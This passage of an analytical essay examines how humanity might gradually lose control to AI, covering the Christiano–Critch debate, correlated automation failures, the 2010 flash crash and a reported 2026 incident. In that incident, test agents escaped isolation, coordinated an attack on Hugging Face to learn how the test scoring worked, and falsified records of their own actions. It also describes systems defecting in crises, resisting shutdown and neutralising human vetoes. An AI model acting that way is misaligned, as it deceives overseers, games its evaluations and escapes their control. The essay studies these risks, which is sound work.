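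Elections might also continue but decide less. If politicians relied on AI systems to recommend laws, write them and explain what they mean, voters could replace the politicians but not the systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise notes that people could keep formal authority after losing any effective influence.

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit argues that the usual replies to his warnings about AI are each reasonable alone, but that each assumes some other part of society still depends on people. When he says that workers will lose economic power, people reply that the state will redistribute the money. When he says that the state will need its citizens less, they reply that democratic institutions and cultural values will restrain it. When he says that culture may drift too, they look for an economic or political solution. He rejects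 the reply that aligned AI will solve the problem for a related reason, since a powerful company or government would probably have built that AI and decided whom it served.

His reply shows that redistribution makes people more dependent on the state, and that anyone who plans to rely on it should explain why the state would keep paying. It doesn't show that the state would stop. A constitution, a habit of obeying election results and an army loyal to the law can restrain a government even when it doesn't need its citizens. Governments already protect some people who have very little leverage, such as severely disabled children.

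The parts of the argument therefore need different assumptions. Wages can shrink as a share of income, and governments can come to depend less on taxpayers, while property and elections work as they do now. People would then have lost a safeguard but not yet control. For the population as a whole to lose control, owners would have to be unable to direct what they own, or governments would have to ignore voters or leave them nothing important to decide. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why each could happen, but their historical examples all come from societies that still needed people, so we can't infer from them how long property rights and elections would last in a society that didn't.

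## Whether competition alone is enough if every system serves its owner

Suppose engineers solve intent alignment, so that every AI system tries to do what its owner wants. Shareholders could then direct their companies and ministers could direct their departments, and much of what goes wrong in Christiano's stories wouldn't happen. Critch thinks people could lose control anyway, because competition would push each owner into choices that none of them likes. Christiano challenged this in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* in 2021, and researchers still debate the points they raised.

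### Why an aligned firm would stop paying its shareholders

Firms in the Production Web end up producing for the sake of producing. Christiano asked why a firm would do that if all its machines worked to benefit the shareholders. An aligned firm would also automate fully, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would use the proceeds as its owners wished. People already compete, save and invest, and most of what they make still ends up as things somebody wants. Christiano couldn't see why this would change once aligned machines did the competing.

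He also asked why nobody in the story gets a warning. An AI chief executive that served its board would explain what was coming and ask the board to help prevent it. If food and oxygen were running short, aligned systems would work as hard to secure them as they did to power the factories.

Critch answered that the boards can't agree to slow down together, so by then each has knowingly given up the meetings where this conversation would happen in order to move faster. Each such concession makes the firm slightly less aligned. Critch added that firms can easily agree on simple goals such as higher production, but find it much harder to agree on something as complicated as protecting human values.

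Christiano replied that this system isn't aligned at all. A system that keeps its owner content with each decision while moving further and further from what the owner really wants is a standard example of the problem alignment researchers are trying to solve. An aligned system might need a meeting to learn which of two products the board prefers, but it would already know that the board doesn't want to die.

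Another commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano had different assumptions about how much work the meeting would involve. If a small team can fix the system in a couple of days, a firm that skips the meeting has a nearly aligned system, and its problem is competition with other firms. If the fix takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the engineers never solved alignment. Critch seems to have assumed the first case and Christiano the second.

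The disagreement affects what researchers should work on. Critch expected rich companies to put plenty of effort into making their systems do what they want, so he thought a new researcher would do more good by studying how companies and countries could bargain. Christiano pointed out that in Critch's story these companies try and fail, since their shareholders end up with nothing.

### Whether aligned systems could arrange a truce

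Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thought that owners with aligned systems could ask those systems to design ways of cooperating that the owners lack. Even an uncooperative system would have a reason to turn itself into a cooperative one if it saw a small chance that its counterparts would do the same. She wanted more research on this, but found it plausible that solving alignment between one system and one owner would solve most of the cooperation problem too.

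Even a small chance that a rival will cooperate can be enough to justify a promise to cooperate, because the promise can be conditional. Suppose two firms earn 1 each while they race and would earn 3 each if both slowed down. One firm's system adopts a rule that it will slow down only if it can confirm that the other system has adopted the same rule, so the firm never slows down alone. If adopting the rule costs 0.1 and the other firm adopts it with probability p, the expected gain is 2p − 0.1, and adopting it is worthwhile whenever p is above 5 percent.

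Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, explains why it is difficult for one country to confirm that another's AI will keep a promise. An inspecting AI might have to examine all of the other AI's code and training data. The other country won't allow this because it fears the inspector would pass on what it learned. The countries would first need an inspector that both trust, and each would need to inspect that inspector too.

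Carl Shulman, who also studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in the 2021 comments that a truce wouldn't need many members. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion a year at the time, and China more than $14 trillion. A handful of governments could force everyone else to slow down, and could sacrifice a lot for safety while staying ahead of smaller rivals. Their aligned advisers would tell them that they and their families would die if the race continued. Shulman therefore expected them to act as they had over nuclear war, where leaders' own lives are at stake, rather than as they had over climate change.

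He accepted that America and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, and that his argument would weaken if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers. Critch replied that he saw a 10 percent or greater chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control over their technology this century until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at 3 percent at most. He gave no calculation for either figure, so they mainly show how much the two men disagreed.

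An adviser can also be honest but wrong. One commenter imagined military systems that recommend automatic threats to their leaders because they overrate their bargaining skill, and so start a war nobody wanted. Shulman thought a system good enough for leaders to trust with nuclear weapons would also be good at forecasting this danger. The commenter was less sure, because leaders might see a system succeed at many other tasks and assume it was just as good at war. Intent alignment doesn't settle this, because it concerns what a system is trying to do, not how well it does it.

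### What it costs to look after people

Critch worried that actors that want only to acquire more resources would outcompete those that also want other things, such as good relationships between parents and children. Christiano thought this would happen extremely slowly.

Suppose a firm or state spends a fraction f of its reinvestable output on people in ways that don't help it grow, while a rival spends nothing on people. The first then grows at 1 − f times the rival's rate, so it doubles (1 − f)N times while the rival doubles N times. If they started out equal, the first is then 2^(−fN) times as large as the rival.

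| Share spent on people | After 10 doublings | After 30 doublings | After 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 81% | 50% |
| 5% | 71% | 35% | 3% |
| 20% | 25% | 1.6% | 0.0001% |

Ten doublings multiply the rival's output by about 1,000, and 100 doublings by about 10^30. Growth that large may not be possible. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much, so 44 doublings of energy use would require the Sun's entire output. After 44 doublings, a firm that spent 1 percent on people would still be 74 percent as large as its rival.

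Christiano estimated that if people save 99 percent of their income on average and one person saves 95 percent, that person's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The formula gives a fall of about 31 percent, so his case was somewhat stronger than he claimed.

Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run. He was worried about the early years, when fairly ruthless actors might pull ahead before anyone organised against them. The main burden in those years could be delay. If a board's reviews stretch a firm's doubling time from 12 months to 15, its growth rate falls by 20 percent, even if the reviews cost almost no money. After ten years, a rival that started at the same size and kept doubling every 12 months has doubled ten times. The firm has doubled only eight times and is a quarter of the rival's size.

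It also matters whether the burden of serving people grows with the firm. Suppose people need a fixed amount that equals 20 percent of what the firm could reinvest at the start. This becomes a smaller share as the firm grows, and with continuous growth the firm never falls below 80 percent of its rival's size. Food and housing are roughly like this, which favours Christiano. If people instead have to review every important decision, the delay may slow the firm just as much when it is a thousand times larger. Critch's argument is therefore much stronger when applied to supervising machines than to keeping people alive and comfortable.

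Owners can keep control of a firm even when it is smaller than its rival. The firm that fell to a quarter of its rival's size has still grown 256-fold, and its owners may be very rich and fully in charge. They lose control only if the rival can use its size against them, for example by winning a war, seizing their property or outbidding them for land and energy they need. Christiano named war and insecure property as the most obvious ways such competition could do harm. He also noted that taxes usually move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than these differences in growth would.

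Careful actors may also start with a large lead. Suppose careful countries produce 75 percent of the world's output. By the time the other countries have doubled their output ten times, the careful countries' share falls to 74 percent if they spend 1 percent on people, and to 43 percent if they spend 20 percent. At 20 percent, they lose their majority after about eight doublings. That could take centuries at today's growth rates, but only eight years in an economy that doubled every year.

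Christiano also asked why ruthless people would grow faster, since someone who wants a good future can reinvest just as much today and spend the money later. Critch answered that the easiest way for such a person to gain influence would often be to fund or copy the ruthless firms, which would cooperate with one another because they all want the same thing. Christiano asked for an example. He saw no reason for American manufacturers to share their methods freely with Chinese ones, since a firm that gave its methods away would lose to one that sold them. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. But firms that served their shareholders could make the same deal, so this doesn't explain why the ruthless ones would win.

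### Small errors, repeated a million times

Critch objected to calling systems simply aligned or misaligned, because he saw alignment as a matter of degree. He warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect, since small losses compound. If each of a million decisions preserves 99.99 percent of what remains of the owner's wishes, the fraction left at the end is 0.9999 to the power of a million, or about 4 × 10^−44. Christiano was willing to discuss alignment in degrees, but thought the systems in Critch's story were far from fully aligned.

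The calculation assumes that errors are independent, never cancel out and never get corrected. If someone checks the system after every 1,000 decisions and fully corrects it, its alignment never falls below about 90 percent, however many decisions it makes. Even if each check repairs only nine tenths of the damage, alignment settles into a range from about 90 to 99 percent.

Independence matters most if 0.9999 is the chance that a decision doesn't cause a catastrophe. A million independent decisions would then cause about 100 catastrophes. But if all million depend on one component with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty, there is a 99.99 percent chance that none causes a catastrophe and a 0.01 percent chance that they all fail together.

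The danger of small errors therefore depends mostly on whether corrections keep up, and competition gives firms a reason to correct less. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this with a limited amount of human correction spread over a growing number of AI systems. Each system gets less and less correction, until alignment disappears. Alignment can also disappear if people leave the correcting to one another because everyone benefits from it whether or not they help.

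That result would change if AI systems could do much of the correcting. Davidson expects companies to set millions of systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. Systems already fairly well aligned could use those years to improve themselves and each other, so partial alignment might not last long. Badly aligned systems might sabotage the work, but then the danger would be a deliberate grab for power rather than competition. Critch doubted that systems would correct themselves this way unless they started very close to full alignment.

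*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines competition among AI systems that each care about people to some degree. When the systems compete to reach an agreement with people, they bid up the human share until the winner gains nothing by winning. But competition has the opposite effect if each system grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. A single system that cares too little about people then keeps more and grows faster, which is enough to push the human share to or below a certain threshold in finite time.

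Under the growth formula, a system that starts with 1 percent of the economy and spends nothing on people overtakes all the others combined after about 33 doublings if the others spend 20 percent on people, and after more than 660 if they spend 1 percent. The others might notice the system and stop it long before then.

This second result requires a system that isn't aligned enough, so it doesn't show that people lose control when every system is aligned. But it does show how hard it is for every system to be aligned enough. If each of 1,000 systems independently has a 99.9 percent chance of being aligned enough, the chance that all of them are is 37 percent.

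### Whom the systems serve

The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Robert Wiblin in 2025 that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what it was told. Davidson doubts this. He thinks the convincing versions of the argument either assume misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. He guessed that everyone losing power despite alignment being solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

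His main reason is that only dozens of people run the leading countries and AI companies. They deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain, and they could ask truthful AI systems where their rivalry was heading. If they still couldn't agree, they could wait in a bunker while their systems competed, then take control of whatever those systems had won. This plan would not help anyone outside the bunker. It also assumes that the systems would still be loyal after years of fighting for resources.

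Davidson then tried to make the strongest case against his own view, and found it more convincing than he had expected. Customers may prefer AI that flatters them and their political side, and governments may prefer AI that justifies what they already want to do to their rivals. Companies would sell what people want and persuade themselves that it is honest, so even the companies' owners would have no truthful system to warn them. A few people would insist on the truth and invest well enough to keep their share of the world's wealth, but they would own less than 1 percent of it. Davidson still wasn't very worried, because AI has to be accurate wherever people can check it, which may make it more honest elsewhere, and because people who work at AI companies would want truthful systems for their own use.

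This case avoids Christiano's question about the missing warning, because the owners have chosen systems that don't warn them. But a system that tells people what they want to hear while their position gets worse resembles the one Christiano called misaligned in 2021. Whether it counts as aligned depends on whether a system should do what its owner asks or what the owner would want if well informed.

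Kulveit made a similar point in reply to Davidson. He thinks people could still lose control if "aligned" means that a system does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He agrees that they couldn't if it has the stronger sense of carrying out what humanity would want after careful reflection. He expects the AI systems inside a government to serve the institution rather than the people who nominally run it. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes.

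A commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost his throne. The history therefore looks more like a violent takeover, after which later kings gave up power because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. Davidson asked why a president wouldn't notice that the government's AI was serving the state rather than him, and change its goals. Kulveit had pointed out that AI which obeyed the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and that officials and citizens would resist this. A country might therefore choose AI that answers to the state to protect against one man's rule, and later find that it answers to nobody in particular.

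Another co-author of the paper argued that aligned AI can't stop its owner from accepting a bad bargain. A leader might agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then give an AI full control. Leaders who refused might fall behind and would feel pressure to make the same deal. No system disobeys anyone in this example, so it is a clearer case of competition without misalignment than Critch's AI chief executive. But it requires leaders who care little about what happens after their time, and a bargain that gives them a real advantage over those who refuse.

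Size may also be the wrong thing to measure. Richard Ngo (2026), in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, names Christiano and Shulman among the influential people who use economic ideas to forecast AI's future. He thinks such reasoning tends to miss autonomy, the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others are hostile. Political power depends on what would happen in the worst case, even if it rarely happens. For example, a tyrant who executes a few people can frighten everyone else into policing their neighbours.

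The growth formula leaves out whether a country depends on its rival for essential goods, as Ngo's example of free trade shows. America gained economically by moving factories abroad, but he writes that most of its military supply chains now depend on Chinese production. Similarly, a careful country that is 93 percent as large as its rival could be helpless if it gets all its computer chips from that rival, while a much smaller country that makes its own might be safe. Ngo concedes that people who think in economic terms predicted well how AI would spread and how much money it would attract. He suggests that they may do better while institutions are stable and worse once AI systems can hold political power themselves.

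*The Veto Variable* (2026) removes competition from the argument. It describes a single AI system that cares about people's welfare but treats their ability to overrule it as a drawback. Its best strategy is to manage people so that they formally keep this authority but it no longer has any effect. Since most owners would want a veto that works, Christiano could fairly call this system misaligned too, even though it cares about its owner's welfare.

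### Experiments on cooperation among AI agents

Kosoy's hope that AI systems would work out how to cooperate can be partly tested. Researchers often use GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, in which language models share a resource that can run out. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a version in which three or five agents play fishermen for up to 12 months. They all decide at the same time how much to catch, then talk freely, then fish again. The game ends early if the fish stock collapses.

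Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever is left after fishing doubles every month up to that limit. If five agents catch 10 tonnes each, the remaining 50 tonnes grow back to 100, so they can keep fishing at that rate indefinitely. If they catch 15 each, the remaining 25 tonnes grow back to only 50, and the agents can empty the lake the following month.

Most groups in the original experiments failed to preserve the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes this mostly to the agents' failure to reason about the long-term effects of what they took. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which agents preserved a shared resource better when they explicitly considered future consequences. These findings somewhat favor Kosoy's argument, because more capable systems should find it easier to see that an empty lake is bad for everyone.

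But foresight may not be enough. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites other experiments in which stronger reasoning didn't reliably lead to cooperation, and in which capable models failed to cooperate even when they had nothing to lose by cooperating. Competitive pressure can't explain that last failure. The models may have been bad at working together, so the result counts against Kosoy's optimism but doesn't show that Critch is right about the cause.

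*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that agents like these need institutions that change what the agents gain from each choice. In the lake example, a fine worth more than 5 tonnes of fish would remove the reason to catch 15 tonnes instead of 10. Someone would still have to count the catch and collect the fine.

None of these experiments comes close to the situation Critch and Kosoy were arguing about. The fishing agents have no human owners to warn, can't redesign themselves and can't sign contracts that a court would enforce. Many of the models tested are also well behind the best of late 2026. A closer test would give each agent an owner with its own interests, let careless firms grow faster, and allow the agents to propose binding agreements. It would probably have to take place in a simulated market, where cooperation isn't always good for people because sellers who can agree to slow down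 for safety can also agree to raise prices.

### What would have to be true

For people to lose control of systems that really serve their owners, all three conditions in this table would have to hold.

| Condition | Critch's view | The view of Christiano and his allies |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping control costs a lot of growth, for long enough to matter | Likely in the early years, when speed counts most | Unlikely once alignment works, because the cost is tiny |
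| Actors that fall behind can't protect themselves | Likely, as ruthless cultures come to dominate or threaten others | Possible through war or theft, but the leading powers start far ahead |
| Owners can't agree to slow down, even with good advice | Likely without better methods of bargaining | Unlikely, because few actors have to agree and their own lives are at stake |

The last condition is the most important of those in dispute, because a binding agreement would remove the pressure however great the disadvantage of caution was. Alignment also helps least directly with this condition. An honest adviser can tell a president that the race will end badly, but the president still has to believe that the other side will stop.

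The two sides disagree less about what happens when alignment is only partly solved. Shulman said that competition is the main reason people would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. Critch agreed with a reader that the Production Web would stop being plausible if people solved either alignment or coordination. The scenario is therefore most dangerous when both are only half solved, because systems are then good enough for owners to rely on, but agreements are too weak to let anyone wait for better ones.

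## When the loss can no longer be reversed

A country that hands too many decisions to AI can recover if people notice the mistake and take the decisions back. Three things could stop them. People may depend on the systems so heavily that switching them off would itself be a disaster. The systems, or the people who profit from them, may be able to resist. Or perhaps nobody will understand the systems well enough to know what to change.

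### Dependence, defence and incomprehension

Christiano described all three problems to Filan in 2021. If AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people who stop delegating to it have no one else to delegate to. He imagined 10 billion people alongside 100 billion AI systems of about human ability. If those systems turned against people, they could seize the machinery people would need to reassign the work. And people might not even be sure whether things were going well or badly.

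Dependence alone may only delay a reversal. Suppose AI systems distribute a country's food, shops hold enough for three weeks, and people would need six months to learn to do this themselves. Switching the systems off today would cause a famine. But the country could train people for six months while the systems keep running, then switch the systems off. This plan would fail if the systems sabotage the training, nobody is left who can teach, or the population has grown too large to feed without machines.

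A shutdown can be resisted without weapons. Shareholders can go to court, and workers and customers can vote against a shutdown that would make them poorer. Christiano also expected many people to sympathise with the AI systems in a conflict.

People can't repair an AI system they don't understand, but they can still turn it off. If they depend on a system, shutting it down would be too disruptive, though they can still repair it if they understand it. When they depend on a system they don't understand, they can do neither, even if it doesn't resist them.

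The stories rely on these obstacles to different degrees:

| Story | Dependence | Defence | Incomprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part I of *What failure looks like* | Countries that slow down fall behind | Millions of systems work against reform | The main obstacle |
| Part II | Makes a collapse unrecoverable | The main obstacle after the collapse | Lets influence-seeking systems pass as honest |
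| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Stopping alone means military weakness | Decisive at the end | Comes first, as people stop being able to check the sensors |
| Production Web | Firms supply people's basic needs | Firms protect their facilities | Boards can't tell whom the firms serve |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | People live on payments they can't replace | The state no longer needs human police | Laws become too complicated to follow |
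| Sudden takeover | Minor | The main obstacle | Minor |

A country that kept food reserves and trained staff would be safer in the Production Web scenario, at least before the firms became well defended, but these measures would do little against a sudden takeover.

### How separate failures become one collapse

Christiano's correlated automation failure starts with an ordinary shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems make mistakes because they face conditions unlike those they were trained for, and their mistakes disrupt other systems. After a flood, for example, a shipping system might send lorries to closed ports, a factory's system might halt production for lack of parts, and a bank's system might cut off the factory's credit. People make things worse because they are frightened and the usual rewards for doing their jobs have broken down.

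This can happen even if none of these systems has a bad goal. Influence-seeking systems add a second danger, because the crisis changes what they gain by cooperating. Suppose continued cooperation is worth 10 to such a system, and a position of power after a permanent collapse is worth 20. If it stops cooperating and society recovers, people remove it and it gets nothing. The system then does better by not cooperating only if the chance of recovery is below 50 percent.

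In normal times that chance might be 90 percent, so the system cooperates. A war lowers it to 60 percent, and the first accidental failures lower it to 45. Every influence-seeking system with these payoffs now gains by defecting, and each defection makes recovery even less likely. The systems don't have to agree on a plan, because they can all detect the same opportunity.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* places the collapse in a time of crisis because a society that depends more and more on machines loses its ability to recover from a failure during a war before it loses that ability in peacetime. The collapse might look like an ordinary accident or conflict, except that influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards. Christiano thought people could withstand such a failure only if they made a large and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on fragile machines.

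His quieter ending, in which military leaders find that an order has been ignored, could happen without such a crisis. Influence-seeking systems could reach this point legally or through manipulation, as leaders come to rely on a complicated system with many parts to keep control. An army might carry out a thousand routine orders but ignore one to dismantle its own command system, so people might not discover the loss until some time after it happened.

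### Ten safeguards with one weakness

People often protect against failures by adding backups. Suppose a power company has ten safeguards, each of which fails 1 percent of the time, and a disaster happens only if all ten fail at once. If the failures are independent, the probability of a disaster is 0.01^10, or 10^−20, which is small enough for the company to ignore.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause they all share, such as a fault in an AI model used by all ten. All ten then fail together about once in 1,000 times. The remaining failures add almost nothing to that figure.

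Ten more safeguards built on the same model would leave the risk at 1 in 1,000. Two independent safeguards would both fail only 1 time in 10,000, so they would protect the company better than the original ten. But an engineer who tested each safeguard separately would measure a 1 percent failure rate for all of them and miss the difference.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that failures may become correlated when essential institutions share models, infrastructure or ways of making decisions. Competition can encourage this sharing, because firms that want the best available model may all buy the same one.

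### The flash crash of 2010

Automated systems have already failed together in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, American share indexes, already down after bad economic news from Europe, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the official account by staff of the American futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), describes a liquidity crisis in the E-Mini, a futures contract based on the S&P 500 share index. In a liquidity crisis, too few people are willing to trade near the current price.

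In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at one of the regulators, said there was no single culprit. Sellers were already struggling to find buyers when one firm used a computer program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth over $4 billion. Traders who profit from price differences between markets then spread the disruption across them within minutes.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The trade association FIA explains that new orders can arrive during such a pause, so the exchange can match them with the waiting sales. After the pause, prices stabilised and began to rise. The selling program kept running until 2:51, so the market recovered before anyone had dealt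 with the sale that set off the crash.

The recovery was only partial at first. The E-Mini still had far fewer offers to buy and sell than before, and a second liquidity crisis had begun elsewhere in the market at about the time of the pause. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at wildly wrong prices.

FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. American markets now also have price limits for individual shares. A share that stays at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds enters a five-minute trading pause, according to the LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026).

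The crash shows that automated systems can drive one another into failure faster than people can respond, and that a safeguard installed in advance can stop them. But the conditions for recovery were unusually good. The trading programs had nothing to gain from preventing a recovery, and they couldn't override the exchange. Buyers still had some idea of what the shares were worth. The exchange could also halt trading for five seconds without hurting anyone, which wouldn't be possible with a power grid.

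### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had launched tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

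Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments.

The 700 agents' failures were connected, because the agents ran on a few models, many had the same kind of faulty task, and they could read one another's messages. Suppose an isolated agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting such an attack. Among 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one will is 11 percent, and it will probably act alone. If agents can recruit each other, the first one may bring in hundreds, a risk that tests of single agents would miss.

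The damage was limited. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. The company said the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently linked to cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says the models were running with reduced safeguards and that an internal research model was the main driver.

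Nobody's food or electricity depended on these agents, and they were pursuing a better score more than lasting power. The incident is therefore good evidence that many AI agents can cooperate against their developer's wishes, but much weaker evidence that people would be unable to stop them.

Such an event can be hard to understand. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were looking more for information about how the scorer worked. The agents had also studied how to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

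The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although the agents were often unreliable and some of the communication was missing from the data. Hugging Face also needed AI to analyse the attack on it. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that safety restrictions in closed models blocked this analysis, so the company switched to an open model that it could run and adapt on its own. A society trying to recover from a much larger failure might have to rely on AI systems with the same fault as the ones that failed.

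### When good repairs remove the warning

People may wait for a warning shot before they act, because the size of the danger is hard to estimate and prevention may be expensive. Christiano pointed out that good engineering can prevent that warning.

Suppose a company's AI systems contain 100 faults. Ninety cause minor trouble early on, and engineers fix those. The other ten have no noticeable effect until the systems are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The company's safety record looks excellent, so a government sees little reason to pay for larger reforms. Worse engineers might have let some of the 90 faults cause serious accidents, and the resulting reforms might have caught the other ten.

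The repairs are still worth making because they remove 90 faults, but the improved record shouldn't be treated as evidence about faults that haven't yet appeared. A company can avoid some of this problem by publishing its small failures and looking for shared causes. The Decoder reported that after the Hugging Face incident, METR called for investigations into whether a developer's planned fixes address the root causes.

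The events of 2026 test this argument. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot". It paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*) and tightened its monitoring, internet restrictions and isolation of agents. But California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges that another agent escaped its test environment on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours. If that is correct, OpenAI's changes hadn't removed the underlying problem.

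California also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had made only 27 public. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. The claims do suggest that the public can also miss a warning shot because only employees of the responsible company see it. An attack on an outside company was much harder to keep private.

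Larger reforms moved more slowly. The warning had not removed the competitive pressure, and at a Senate hearing in September, senators disagreed over whether slowing AI would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). By early December, three substantial federal bills on advanced AI were under discussion. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judged one of them the strongest, but most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

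Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, came two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. It would let the government order the most powerful AI systems to slow down or stop. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill defines an incident as something that happens outside structured testing, and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The July breach began in a test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill as written might not have applied to the breach that prompted it.

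So far, the evidence partly supports Christiano. Narrow repairs came within weeks, while broader measures were still proposals months later. But a medium-sized warning did occur, and politicians took it seriously enough to draft laws. People also disagreed about what it meant. In November, Hugging Face's own chief executive put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at "close to zero", according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). The incident can't settle how likely such a catastrophe is, because one recoverable attack is not enough to estimate how often an unrecoverable one would happen.

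### Telling low influence from permanent loss

People can have very little influence over AI systems and still be able to regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0 to 1 for how much effective influence people have now, and a separate probability that they will keep or regain meaningful influence, given some process that threatens it.

Showing that the loss is permanent requires explaining why every realistic way to regain control would remain unavailable. A low value on the scale isn't enough because it describes only the present, and a low probability of recovery isn't enough because it is only a forecast. Even if people fail to regain control by a certain date, they might succeed later.

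Two countries could get the same result in a survey of who makes decisions but differ in how easily they could take control back from AI. Suppose AI systems make 80 percent of the important decisions in both. In one, ministries still employ people who can do the work, parliament can cancel contracts, and other suppliers are available. In the other, the experts have gone and the systems control the records that a replacement would need.

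A government could test whether the loss is still reversible by trying to take some decisions back. Each year, it could pick a public service at random, change its AI system's goal or return the work to people for a month, and have inspectors with their own sources of information check what happened. If the service followed the new instructions and kept working, people could still take back control of that service. If the order had no effect, or repeated attempts failed for reasons nobody could fix, the loss would look much more permanent.

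Such a drill is a better test of whether people depend on an AI system or fail to understand it than of whether the system would defend its position. An influence-seeking system would have good reason to give up one service for a month if obedience helped it keep the rest. A government could learn more by trying to take back something the system needed to stay in power, but if the system resisted successfully, the government might have no way to undo the damage.

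## Public resistance, regulation and agreements to slow down

People who feel they are losing control may fight back long before it is gone. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios mostly leave this out. He examines Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario and *Gradual Disempowerment*, and finds that both describe feedback that makes the danger worse, such as companies using the profits from automation to weaken limits on it, but little feedback that reduces the danger, such as layoffs leading to strikes and then to laws against further layoffs.

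Jedlička thinks two camps could form. People whose jobs and investments depend on AI companies would defend them, and people who had lost work or independence would organise against them. The second camp might be stronger than earlier opponents of machinery, because many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled. Unions in creative industries have already gone on strike over AI.

His historical examples are less encouraging. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, but he accepts that the direct effects were often short-lived. Similar resistance to AI might only delay a loss of control, unless the resistance led to lasting laws.

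He also thinks that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology exists, which he calls a "social singularity". In a bank run, customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. People who expect AI to take their jobs could likewise force governments to restrict it early. But expectations can also speed up AI development, because a country that expects its rival to race has a reason to start first.

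Countries also differ more than the scenarios suggest. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, China's government tightly controls how companies deploy AI, and the United States relies largely on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore doubts that people everywhere would lose control in the same way. A region that kept people in charge might later help others recover, but only if it could still defend itself.

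His criticism applies less to Christiano and Critch, who include resistance in their scenarios and expect it to fail. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano predicts that popular movements for reform will generally be badly directed, and that countries that slow down will quickly fall behind. In one version of Critch's Production Web, people demand a shutdown, but governments can't carry it out without a civil war. The disagreement is mainly over whether resistance would work, and the events of 2026 provide an early test.

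### Who slowed down in 2026

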